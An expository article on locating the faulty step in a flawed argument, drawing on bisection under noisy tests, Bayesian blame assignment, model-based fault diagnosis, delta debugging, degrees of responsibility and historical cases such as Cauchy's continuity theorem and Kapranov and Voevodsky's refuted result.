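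When a claim passes, the checker should remove only that claim and any others that no longer have a path to the false conclusion. After step 5 passes, steps 1 to 4 stay, because they still lead to the conclusion through step 6. The next midpoint is step 6, which is false, so the checker keeps only steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The checker then tests step 3, which is also false, leaving steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true, so step 3 is the faulty step. This took four tests, while walking back from the conclusion one input at a time could have taken seven.

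This rule can't identify a sound step as faulty. When a single candidate remains, it is a false claim, and each of its inputs has passed a truth test. But because the rule eliminates fewer steps, Git's guarantees on the number of tests no longer apply. Shapiro's debugger avoids the problem because each result in its tree feeds into only one other result. A checker could also use Git's rule and then test the inputs of the step it identifies. In the example, step 4 would fail that test, and the search could continue from there.

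### When the tests are unreliable

Truth tests are sometimes wrong in practice. A person may miscalculate, and a test that has a language model complete the argument several times from the midpoint gives varying results. Suppose an argument is a chain of 1,024 steps, every claim is true up to the fault and false from there on, and each test independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. Plain bisection then finds the fault only 35% of the time, because a single wrong result discards the half containing the fault.

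The obvious remedy is to test each midpoint five times and go with the majority. A majority of five is wrong about 0.86% of the time, so a search through ten midpoints takes 50 tests and still fails about 8% of the time. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) points out that the number of repeats also has to grow with the number of midpoints, so the checker needs to know in advance roughly how long the search will be.

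Information theory shows how much room there is for improvement. The information in a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability p is at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A perfectly reliable answer is worth one bit and a coin toss is worth nothing. At a 10% error rate an answer is worth 0.53 bits. Picking out one step from 1,024 takes ten bits, and therefore about 19 tests. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, for long lists, a method that may fail with probability δ still needs about (1 − δ) times this number on average, which is about 17 if the checker accepts an 8% chance of failure.

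To get closer to this limit, the checker can keep a probability for each possible location of the fault and always test the claim at the median, the point with half of the probability on each side. Suppose the first test finds claim 512 true. The chance that the fault comes later rises from 50% to 90%, and the median moves to near claim 740, so the checker tests there next. Plain bisection would go to claim 768. If later results point the other way, the median moves back, so the search can recover from an early mistake. Burnashev and Zigangirov gave a method for this setting in 1974. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) attributes to them a bound under which the method needs about 32 tests on average to match the 8% failure rate.

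| Method | Average number of tests | Chance of blaming the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bisection | 10 | 65% |
| Majority of five at each midpoint | 50 | 8% |
| Same, but stopping once three results agree | 33 | 8% |
| Burnashev and Zigangirov | At most about 32 | 8% |
| Theoretical minimum | About 17 | 8% |

Once three results out of five agree, the other two can't change the majority, and skipping them saves a third of the work. For an argument of this length, stopping early in this way (third row) gets most of the benefit of the method in the fourth row.

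Karp and Kleinberg (2007) studied a harder problem, in which the error rate is unknown and varies from place to place, and tests near the boundary may be little better than guesses. The goal is only to find a point close enough to the boundary, which suits an argument that gradually becomes false through many small approximations, none of them clearly the faulty step. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two methods would need fewer tests than repetition only on lists longer than about 10 to the power of 100 billion. Gretta and Price's own method, which runs most of its tests at the median, did better than repetition in their experiments on lists of 1,000 or more, and used 2.3 times fewer tests on a list of a billion.

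All these methods work only if errors vary from one test to the next, but a checker who misunderstands claim 512 will probably misunderstand it again. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) handles comparisons that give the same wrong answer every time by searching over groups of neighbouring items instead of repeating a test on one item. Similarly, a checker can test claims 510, 511 and 513 as well as 512. This locates the fault only approximately, but local checks can then cover the few remaining steps.

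Unlike plain bisection, the noisy methods assume that the claims change from true to false only once, because they count a true result at claim 512 as evidence that the fault comes later. With several faults, the claims may alternate between true and false, and correct results can look like noise. Whichever method the checker uses, it makes sense to finish with a local check of the step it identifies, which takes little work and will often expose a wrong verdict.

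### How bisection fails

Sometimes the checker can't test the midpoint. In Git, a version may not run, and the developer can tell Git to skip it and try another. According to the manual, if the skipped version is next to the one that introduced the bug, Git can't determine which of them is responsible. Similarly, if claim 500 of an argument is true, claim 521 is false and nobody can test the claims between them, the search can't narrow the fault to a single step, but it still reduces the possibilities from 1,024 to 21.

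Ambiguous claims cause trouble that is harder to notice. "The product of two natural numbers is at least as large as either of them" is true if the natural numbers start at 1 and false if they start at 0, since 0 × 5 is less than 5. If the author starts at 1 and the checker at 0, the checker will reject a claim that is true in the author's sense and search the wrong half. Often the only sign comes at the end, when bisection leads to a step that seems valid even though its input was judged true and its output false. A valid step can't lead from a true input to a false output, so the checker has misjudged the input, the output or the inference, and should ask whether a word has changed its meaning. If the author changed the meaning partway through, the step where it changed is the faulty one.

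The steps may also be too coarse. Caballero and colleagues note that an algorithmic debugger can only narrow a bug down to a whole routine, which the programmer must then search by hand. In a proof, the search may also end at a line that omits ten pages of calculation, and someone has to write those out before the checker can bisect again.

Proofs by contradiction need more care, because they start from the opposite of what the author wants to prove and derive an absurdity from it. To prove that √2 is irrational, an author supposes that √2 = p/q for whole numbers p and q with no common factor, and shows that p and q must both be even. If bisection lands on the line "p is even", the checker has no value to test, because no such p exists. The checker could read the line as "if √2 = p/q, then p is even", which is true, but only because the assumption is false, and "if √2 = p/q, then p is odd"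 is true for the same reason. If the checker instead tries whole numbers that make p/q close to √2, such as 7 and 5, the line fails even though the author's reasoning is good. Either result can send the search into the wrong half of the argument.

A similar problem arises in debugging when a program calls a routine with an invalid input, such as a factorial routine with a negative number. No result would be correct, but if the programmer marks the result "wrong", the debugger will search inside the factorial routine. Caballero and colleagues therefore recommend a third answer, "inadmissible", which indicates that the problem is in the input the routine received.

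With a proof by contradiction, the checker can avoid the problem by first testing the result the proof is meant to establish. If the result is true, the checker can skip the proof, even if it is bad. If the result is false, the assumption is true, and the checker can test the claims made under it in the usual way. For example, a careless author might adapt the proof about √2 to argue that √4 is irrational. The author supposes that √4 = p/q, infers that p² = 4q², so p² is a multiple of 4, and concludes that p is a multiple of 4. But √4 is 2, so p = 2 and q = 1 satisfy the assumption. These values also satisfy p² = 4q², and p² is a multiple of 4, but p is not, so the last inference is faulty.

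### Searching with local checks alone

A checker who has only local checks can't halve the set of suspect steps, because a step that passes normally clears only itself. If the argument has one fault and every step is equally suspect, checking the steps in any order takes about n/2 checks on average. For 1,024 steps that is about 512 local checks, while bisection needs ten truth tests. Truth tests are therefore worth using even when each one takes 50 times as long as a local check.

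The order of local checks matters when some steps are more likely to be faulty than others. In the 1,000-step argument with ten hard steps, checking the hard ones first reduces the average from about 500 checks to about 98, assuming exactly one fault. People can also divide the local checks, since none depends on another's result, so 32 people can each take 32 steps. But 31 people with truth tests could test 31 evenly spaced claims at once, narrow the search to 32 steps, and finish in a second round.

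A checker can often test only some of the claims. If only every 32nd claim in the 1,024-step chain is easy to test, five truth tests narrow the search to 32 steps, and about 16 local checks then find the fault. Even when no claim is easy to test, two solvers who disagree about the conclusion can sometimes use the same halving method to narrow their disagreement.

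## Deciding which step is responsible when several could be

Bisection needs testable intermediate claims, and there may be none when a prediction in physics fails. The physicist derives the prediction from a theory and assumptions about the instruments and surroundings, then observes only the final number. In a passage that Mayo (1996) quotes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Duhem explained that the failure shows that some assumption in the group is wrong but not which one. He added that a physicist who blames one assumption is implicitly accepting all the others.

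The philosopher W. V. Quine made the stronger claim, as Laudan summarizes it in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may". Logic does allow a lot of this. Someone determined to keep line 5 of Freed's proof, a = b + a, could drop the condition that a is not 0 and let both numbers be 0. Lines 5 to 7 would then be true, and the first false claim would be in line 8. But nobody has a reason to do that, and in practice we need to decide which claims the evidence gives us most reason to give up.

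### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that a failed prediction can cast great doubt on one assumption and almost none on another. In his example, observations showed that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. The calculation also assumed that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to matter. If the Earth turns more slowly, the Moon appears to move faster. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption about friction.

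Dorling (1982) repeats the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. The theory starts with a probability of 90% and the assumption with 60%, independently of each other. If both are true, the observation can't occur. If the assumption is false, the observation is 50 times as likely as if only the theory were false, because hardly any rival to Newton's theory would make the Moon speed up by itself.

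| Newton's theory | Friction is negligible | Probability before | Relative chance of the observation | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| True | False | 36% | 50 | 89.7% |
| False | True | 6% | 1 | 0.3% |
| False | False | 4% | 50 | 10.0% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the total of those products. The probability of the theory has fallen from 90% to 89.7%, and that of the assumption from 60% to 0.3%.

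An astronomer who knew only that the prediction had failed would have given the theory a probability of 78% and the assumption 13%. The rest of the difference comes from knowing how it failed. The same kind of evidence is often available for a proof or a calculation. Learning only that the conclusion is false raises the probability of error in every step by the same factor, but if a derivation gives exactly twice the right answer, it makes sense to look first at the steps that could have introduced a factor of 2.

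Mayo objects that Dorling's calculation reproduces the astronomers' judgement without justifying it. If we swap the theory and the assumption throughout, the same arithmetic sharply lowers the theory's probability and barely changes the assumption's. Duhem's problem therefore remains, now as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

The starting probabilities matter less than this suggests. Dorling shows that if the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, the theory falls only to 56%, while the assumption still falls to 6.7%. The result depends mostly on the factor of 50. Dorling contrasts this case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain rising living standards, so Dorling thinks the failed prediction severely damaged Marx's theory. But the factor of 50 is also an estimate, and a less reliable one,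 because it has to cover rival theories that nobody has thought of yet.

Mayo would test each step that could be responsible separately. When one result from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of light, astronomers argued over whether the theory or a distorted mirror was at fault. Arthur Eddington used an analysis of the data to argue that it was the mirror. His known enthusiasm for Einstein's theory added nothing to his argument and only made opponents more suspicious. If nobody can carry out such a test, Mayo is willing to leave the question open.

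Mayo is right that a probability of 0.3% doesn't show that friction matters. That probability is still a good reason to investigate friction first, and tides do slow the Earth's rotation.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

Testing suspect steps separately requires a list of them, and if more than one step may be faulty, the list has to include combinations. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) and de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987) showed how to draw up such a list when troubleshooting machines. The methods also apply to arguments, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* counts "steps in a logical inference" among the components that can fail.

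Both papers use a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders.

| Component | What it should do | Expected output | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | 3 × 2 | X = 6 | Not yet measured |
| Multiplier M2 | 2 × 3 | Y = 6 | Not yet measured |
| Multiplier M3 | 2 × 3 | Z = 6 | Not yet measured |
| Adder A1 | X + Y | 12 | 10 |
| Adder A2 | Y + Z | 12 | 12 |

The first stage is to find the conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the measurements. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1's output would be 12. The measured output is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set. Adding components to a conflict set always gives another conflict set, so only the minimal ones matter. A conflict set is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that is no longer a conflict set.

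The second minimal conflict set is less obvious, because it involves the adder whose output is correct. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then X is 6, and since A1's output is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 also work, Z is 6 and A2's output should be 4 + 6 = 10. The observed output is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set.

The second stage is to find the diagnoses, which are the minimal sets of components whose failure would be consistent with everything measured if all the other components work. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of each conflict set, and it is minimal if every member is needed.

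A proposed set of faulty components must include at least one member of every conflict set. Otherwise, all the members of some conflict set would have to be working, which is impossible. If the proposed set does include a member of each, the remaining components do not contain a whole conflict set, so they can all be working.

De Kleer and Williams build up the diagnoses one conflict set at a time:

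1. Before any measurement, the only diagnosis is that nothing is faulty.
2. The conflict set {M1, M2, A1} rules that out and leaves three diagnoses: {M1}, {M2} and {A1}.
3. {M1} and {A1} also hit {M1, M3, A1, A2}, so they survive. {M2} does not, so it needs one more member, which gives {M2, M1}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A1} and {M2, A2}.
4. {M2, M1} and {M2, A1} are superfluous, because {M1} and {A1} are already enough.

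That leaves four diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. The last two each describe errors that cancel in the second total. If M2 produced 4, the first total would be 10, as measured, but the second would also be 10 unless an error in M3 or A2 added the missing 2.

A diagnosis is only a possible explanation. The real set of faults may be larger, since M1 and M3 could both be broken. Reiter also proves that if every component outside a diagnosis works, every component in it must be faulty. This makes Duhem's remark precise, because blaming M1 alone means assuming that the other four components work.

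For an argument with a false conclusion, the first conflict set consists of the concluding step and every step upstream of it. Without other evidence, each of those steps is a diagnosis by itself. Each further step whose claim turns out to be false gives another conflict set, made up of that step and the steps upstream of it. In the ten-step calendar argument, discovering that 1 January 1901 was not a Wednesday gives a conflict set of five steps, all of which were in the first set. The checker can therefore set the other five aside for now. Bisection works by producing smaller and smaller conflict sets in this way.

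If two arguments reach false conclusions, their conflict sets partly overlap, and there is only one fault, the fault must be in a step that both sets contain. In the circuit, assuming a single fault leaves only M1 and A1 as candidates.

### Choosing the most informative test

With several diagnoses left, the checker has to decide what to measure next. De Kleer and Williams give each candidate set of faults a probability and choose the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which in bits is

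H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the true set of faults. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

The calculation is simpler when every candidate implies a definite result for a measurement, because the expected fall in entropy then equals the entropy of the result. The best measurement is therefore the one whose result the checker is least able to predict. For a true-or-false test, that means a claim with about a 50% chance of being true.

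Suppose each component independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. Given the two measured totals, the diagnoses {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 47.8%. If M1 is the only faulty component, X should be 4, and if A1 is, X should be 6. Under both diagnoses, Y and Z should be 6, so measuring Y or Z would do little to distinguish between them. In de Kleer and Williams's figures, converted to bits, measuring X should remove about 1.04 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.09 for Y and 0.04 for Z. For a chain of four components with a wrong final output, the same method picks the midpoint to measure, as bisection would.

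De Kleer and Williams then follow a case in which the true faults are M2 and A2.

| Latest measurement | Leading candidates afterwards | Best next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First total is 10 | M1, M2 or A1, 32.3% each | Second total |
| Second total is 12 | M1 or A1, 47.8% each | X |
| X is 6 | A1, 94.2% | Y |
| Y is 4 | M2 and at least one other | Z |
| Z is 6 | M2 and A2, 97.0% | None left |

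After the third measurement the checker is 94.2% sure that A1 is the faulty component, although A1 works. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop once a candidate's probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, which here would have meant replacing the wrong part. The checker would soon notice the mistake, because the first total would still be 10 with a new adder. A checker who thinks they have found the faulty step in an argument can test it the same way, by correcting the step and seeing what now follows from the rest of the argument.

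The method looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing every possible sequence of measurements takes too much computation. It also treats all measurements as equally time-consuming. That suits a circuit better than a proof, where testing one lemma may take a minute and testing the next a month. A checker could allow for this by dividing each test's expected information by the time it takes.

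### Shrinking a contradiction to its core

A large conflict set is not much help, so it is worth having a way to make it smaller. When the members are premises that contradict one another, a minimal conflict set is also called a minimal inconsistent core. Take five claims about a whole number n:

1. n is prime.
2. n is even.
3. n is greater than 10.
4. n is a multiple of 5.
5. n is less than 100.

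No number satisfies all five. The simplest way to find a core is to remove one claim at a time and check whether the rest still contradict one another. If they do, the claim stays out. If they don't, the checker puts it back before moving to the next claim.

Without claim 1, the number could be 20, so claim 1 goes back. Without claim 2, the remaining claims still conflict, since the only prime multiple of 5 is 5, so claim 2 stays out. Claims 3 and 4 both go back, because without them the number could be 5 or 11. Claim 5 stays out, which leaves {1, 3, 4} as the core.

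One pass through the claims is enough. If removing a claim makes the rest consistent, any smaller set of them is also consistent, so a claim needed for the contradiction remains necessary as we remove others.

Starting from the bottom of the list gives a different core, {1, 2, 3}, because the only even prime is 2. A third core is {1, 2, 4}. Finding one core is therefore not enough to repair the set. Someone who found only {1, 2, 3} might give up claim 2 and still be left with the contradiction in {1, 3, 4}. A repair has to remove at least one claim from every core, which means giving up claim 1 or any two of claims 2, 3 and 4.

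Deletion needs one consistency test for each premise, which is slow when there are thousands of premises and only a few matter. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a faster method called delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. It splits the input in half and continues with either half that causes the crash by itself. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input with each piece removed. Whenever a smaller version still causes the crash, the search continues from that version. It stops when removing any single remaining element would prevent the crash.

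The Mozilla web browser once crashed after a user had performed 95 actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Delta debugging reduced these to three actions and one line in 139 tests, whereas deleting one item at a time would have taken 991. This advantage depends on most of the input being irrelevant. In Zeller's worked example, three of eight elements are needed for the failure, and delta debugging takes 19 tests to find them, while deleting one at a time would take eight.

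A program may crash when two matching brackets are both present or both removed, but not when only one is removed. A result can therefore be larger than necessary even if removing any single element would prevent the crash. With premises, if no single one can be removed from a core without losing the contradiction, no group can be either, because adding premises never removes a contradiction. Another core may still be smaller, though, and finding the smallest can require testing a huge number of combinations.

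The consistency test is often the hardest part. The checker has to derive a contradiction to show that some premises conflict, and usually has to find an example in which they are all true, such as n = 20, to show that they are consistent. Reiter points out that no general procedure can decide consistency for every set of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The checker may therefore have to settle for the smallest core they can find, even if a smaller one might exist.

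### Degrees of responsibility

After all this, the checker may have found two or three steps that are definitely faulty and still want to know which of them made the conclusion false. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper first published in 2004, treat this as a matter of degree. Something that contributed to an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before it made the difference. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Something that made no contribution has a responsibility of 0.

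Suppose an event organizer argues that the hall is too small. The organizer states how many adults have booked, adds the 60 children, states how many seats the hall has, and compares the total number of people with the number of seats. In fact 80 adults have booked and the hall has 200 seats, so everyone will fit. Each row of the table is a version of the argument in which both the number of adults and the number of seats are wrong.

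| Adults claimed | Seats claimed | If we correct only the adults | If we correct only the seats | Responsibility of each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 | 140 people, 120 seats: too small | 150 people, 200 seats: large enough | Adults 0, seats 1 |
| 110 | 150 | 140 people, 150 seats: large enough | 170 people, 200 seats: large enough | Adults 1, seats 1 |
| 180 | 120 | 140 people, 120 seats: too small | 240 people, 200 seats: too small | Adults 1/2, seats 1/2 |

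The number of adults is the first false step in all three versions, but its responsibility ranges from 0 to 1. In the first version, the error has no effect on the conclusion. A checker who traces false claims back from the conclusion could easily stop there, and would learn that it was the wrong place to stop only by correcting the number and redoing the comparison. In the third version, either error alone is enough to make the hall seem too small, so correcting only one leaves the conclusion unchanged, but this does not show that the corrected step was harmless.

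The middle row also shows that degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they don't behave like probabilities.

The answer depends on which changes we allow, and the table allows only corrections. If we could also suppose that the organizer had claimed 145 seats, the error in the number of adults would matter in the first row and get a responsibility of 1/2, because 145 seats would hold 140 people but not 150. Chockler and Halpern discuss ruling out unreasonable suppositions for this kind of reason. The test that Zhu, Lai and colleagues use for language models allows more changes, because the model redoes everything after the step it replaces. The test could identify the number of adults as the root cause even in the first row, if the model happened to get the seats right the second time.

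Calculating these degrees also requires knowing which steps are wrong and what the correct versions are. When this is uncertain, Chockler and Halpern use a degree of blame, which is the average responsibility across the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if exactly one step of a 1,000-step argument is faulty and all are equally suspect, each step has a degree of blame of 1/1,000.

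## How mathematicians trace an error from a counterexample

Besides showing that a theorem is false, a counterexample can usually help a checker find the error in the proof. It is a specific object, such as a particular function or map, and most lines of the proof make some claim about it. The checker can substitute it into the proof, as we substituted 1 for both letters in Freed's, and look for the line that fails. This works only if the lines are precise enough to test, so the checker often has to rewrite the proof first.

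### Writing the proof out in numbered steps

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport first wrote proofs about algorithms in the usual way, as a series of lemmas argued in prose and formulas. In *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls getting lost "in a maze of details" and losing track of what he had and hadn't proved. Programmers handle complexity by nesting small pieces inside larger ones, so he started writing proofs that way.

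The top level of a structured proof is a short list of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which is either a sentence naming the earlier steps and assumptions it uses or another numbered list one level down. The last step at each level explains why the steps before it are enough. *Proof that all natural numbers are interesting*, a one-page sample by Lamport (1993), has four top-level steps, and the fourth is just "Q.E.D." with a list of the steps and assumptions it relies on.

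A proof in this form already contains its argument graph, so a checker doesn't have to work out which earlier lines each line depends on. The nesting also helps if the top-level claims are easy to test, because the checker can find the first false one and examine only its proof.

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) says the method makes it harder "to prove things that are not true". His evidence is twenty years of using it himself, and few mathematicians have followed him. In a note on the paper, he says that a mathematical audience received the idea more calmly than an earlier audience had, but was still not ready to try it. Rewriting a long proof is a lot of work, and it is easier to justify once somebody has a counterexample.

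### Running the counterexample through the proof

Augustin-Louis Cauchy's textbook *Cours d'analyse* (1821) contains a famous false theorem. It states that if a series of continuous functions converges at every point, its sum is also continuous. Let s(x) be the sum of the whole series, sₙ(x) the sum of its first n terms, and rₙ(x) the remainder, s(x) − sₙ(x). In Lamport's style, Cauchy's argument goes roughly like this:

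1. s(x + α) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + α) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + α) − rₙ(x), by the definition of the remainder.
2. The part in square brackets is small if α is small enough.
   - 2.1. sₙ is continuous, because it is a finite sum of continuous functions.
   - 2.2. Q.E.D., by 2.1 and the definition of continuity.
3. Both remainders are small if n is large enough.
   - 3.1. The series converges at x, so rₙ(x) becomes small.
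   - 3.2. The series converges at x + α, so rₙ(x + α) becomes small.
   - 3.3. Q.E.D., by 3.1 and 3.2.
4. So s(x + α) − s(x) is small if α is small enough, by 1, 2 and 3.

A simple counterexample is the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … for x between 0 and 1. Its first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 if x is less than 1, but stays at 1 if x is 1. So the sum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, although every term is continuous.

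We can now compare the point 1 with a nearby point 1 − α. Step 1 is true of this series because it is only algebra. Step 2 is true because xⁿ is continuous for each n. Step 3 is true because the remainder is zero at 1 and has size (1 − α)ⁿ at 1 − α, which shrinks as n grows. Step 4 is false, so the fault must be there.

| Distance α from 1 | Terms needed to bring the remainder below 0.1 | Resulting change in the partial sum |
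|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 0.90 |

The change in the partial sum is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, and the remainder has size (1 − α)ⁿ. These always add to 1, so they can't both be small. Step 2 fixes n before α, and step 3 fixes α before n, but step 4 needs a single pair α, n that works for both.

Step 4 would follow if the proof also assumed that, for any tolerance, there is a single n from which the remainders are within that tolerance at every point. Mathematicians now call this uniform convergence. Niels Henrik Abel had published a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem in 1826, but he didn't say what was wrong with the proof. He instead restricted himself to power series, for which the conclusion holds. Philipp Seidel identified the missing premise in 1847, as George Stokes did independently at about the same time. Seidel reasoned that since the theorem had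 exceptions, its proof must rest on a hidden assumption, and he searched the proof for it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this a model of good mathematical practice in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). He calls a counterexample global if it refutes the theorem and local if it refutes a lemma in the proof. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. One proof removes a face, flattens the rest into a network, cuts that into triangles and removes them one by one, assuming that this never changes the total. But removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face and no edges or corners, so the total falls by one. A cube is therefore a local counterexample, although the formula is true of it (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). The prover can fix the proof by removing triangles only from the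 boundary, in a suitable order. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside is a global counterexample, with a total of 4.

The series above is a global counterexample but, at first, not a local one, because it refutes the theorem but none of the lemmas that Cauchy wrote down. Since the theorem is false, the proof must also rely on an unstated assumption that the series refutes. Lakatos's advice in such a case is to keep stating hidden assumptions until one of them is refuted by the counterexample.

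Some historians think Cauchy required the series to converge even at points infinitely close to x, which would make his theorem true. On that reading, his proof has no gap, and his critics meant something different by "converges".

### Small cases and arguments that prove too much

Checkers who have a choice of counterexamples should start with the smallest or most extreme. A well-known joke proof that all horses are the same colour, usually credited to George Pólya, uses induction. One horse is the same colour as itself. Suppose that any n horses share a colour, and take n + 1 horses in a row. The first n share a colour, and so do the last n. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all n + 1 match. The smallest counterexample is two horses of different colours, and it shows that this last step fails when n = 1, because each group is then a single horse and there are no horses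 in the middle.

Someone who tries this with five horses will find nothing wrong, because if any four horses shared a colour, any five would. The inference from n horses to n + 1 is valid for every n except n = 1, because with two horses the two groups have no horse in common. For the same reason, zero, one, the empty set and the point where two quantities become equal are good places to look for an error. The division by zero in Freed's proof is another such error.

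When no counterexample to the theorem is available, a checker can look for other statements that the same argument would prove if it were right. If one of these is known to be false, at least one step must be faulty or must fail to carry over to the new case. The author can answer the objection by pointing to a step that uses a feature of the original problem that the new case lacks.

In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages claiming that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, so nobody could object that the conclusion was false.

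Deolalikar's argument concerned k-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving k variables. When there are almost too many random conditions to satisfy, the solutions break up into a huge number of separate clusters. The manuscript argued that the solution space of a problem in P must have a simpler structure than this, so k-SAT could not be in P.

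Critics discussing the manuscript on Richard Lipton's blog and a shared wiki pointed to a related problem, k-XORSAT, in which each condition fixes whether the number of true variables in a group of k is odd or even. Its solutions form clusters, as those of k-SAT do, but its conditions are linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, so Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. If clustering ruled out a fast algorithm for k-SAT, it would also rule out the one that exists for k-XORSAT.

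Because clustering was well supported in both problems, the objection cast doubt on the claim that every problem in P has a simple solution space. Deolalikar had based that claim on a theorem that describes P in the language of logic. Neil Immerman, one of the people who proved the theorem, wrote within a week that the manuscript covered only a restricted form of the logic, one much weaker than P. Deolalikar defended the approach but never produced a version that specialists accepted.

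By comparing the problem with k-XORSAT, critics could reject the proof without first understanding all of it, and experts then knew which part to read closely. Complexity theorists now use a similar but more general test. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer immediate answers to some fixed set of questions, and showed that P and NP are then equal for some sets and different for others. So any argument that would work for every such set can't settle whether P equals NP.

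### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

Sometimes it is hard to check a counterexample against each step of the proof. In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published their main result about objects called ∞-groupoids. Carlos Simpson refuted it in 1998, but Voevodsky continued to believe it until 2013, and no one published a counterexample to a specific sentence in the proof until 2020.

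Alexander Grothendieck suggested that an algebraic object, called an ∞-groupoid, could capture the shape of a space up to continuous deformation. Its objects would be the points of the space, its 1-morphisms the paths between points, its 2-morphisms the deformations of one path into another, and so on. One obstacle is that joining paths is not quite associative. If each path takes one unit of time, joining a to b and then the result to c gives a path that runs at different speeds from the one obtained by joining b to c first. Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991), in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, avoided this by letting paths have different lengths, which add up when paths are joined. They extended the idea to higher dimensions with "pasting schemes", diagrams that show how the pieces fit together. They claimed that strict groupoids, whose composition is exactly associative, can describe every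 space in this sense.

Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that they can't describe the surface of an ordinary sphere. The reason is a short calculation. Take two deformations a and b that each begin and end with the path that stays put at one point. They can be combined in two ways, "a then b" and "a beside b". In a strict groupoid the two ways obey an exchange rule:

(a beside b) then (c beside d) = (a then c) beside (b then d)

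Let e be the deformation that does nothing. Then

a then b = (a beside e) then (e beside b) = (a then e) beside (e then b) = a beside b

and putting e in the other places gives

a then b = (e beside a) then (b beside e) = (e then b) beside (a then e) = b beside a

So a beside b is exactly equal to b beside a. On a sphere, we can exchange a and b only by sliding them past each other. They can pass on either side, and neither slide can be deformed into the other. A strict groupoid turns both slides into the same equation, so it can't distinguish them.

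Simpson wrote the argument so that it applied to every reasonable way of turning strict groupoids into spaces, including the one in the 1991 paper. This made the refutation general, but it meant he never had to follow Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof. He could say only this much about the proof: if their Propositions 2.7 and 3.5 are true, then their Corollary 3.8 is false. The three results form a conflict set, but with all the reasoning behind them it covers most of the paper. Simpson suspected that the trouble lay in the treatment of identity elements such as e, and conjectured that the argument would work if these held only approximately, though he added that he hadn't checked.

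The individual steps of the proof were also hard to check. Kapranov and Voevodsky wrote only "Obvious" as the proof of one proposition and left the proof of another to the reader. They omitted the detailed definition of a pasting scheme because, they wrote, "these subtleties will not play any essential role in our considerations". They already knew of a negative result by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins, but it applied to groupoids whose morphisms have exact inverses, and Kapranov and Voevodsky's own definition required only approximate ones. In a 2014 article for the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter, Voevodsky recalled that he and Kapranov had considered a criticism similar to Simpson's and convinced each other that it did not apply.

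Voevodsky gave two reasons why the error had lasted. The first was that Simpson had not shown where the mistake was, so it wasn't clear whether the original paper or the counterexample was wrong. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* also says that the error was in one paper or the other. The second was that mathematicians relied on trust based on reputation, and by 1998 Voevodsky and his coauthor were both well known. Others stopped using the result, but nobody challenged it. According to Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years without much progress before he confirmed the error in the autumn of 2013 and called the result "plainly wrong".

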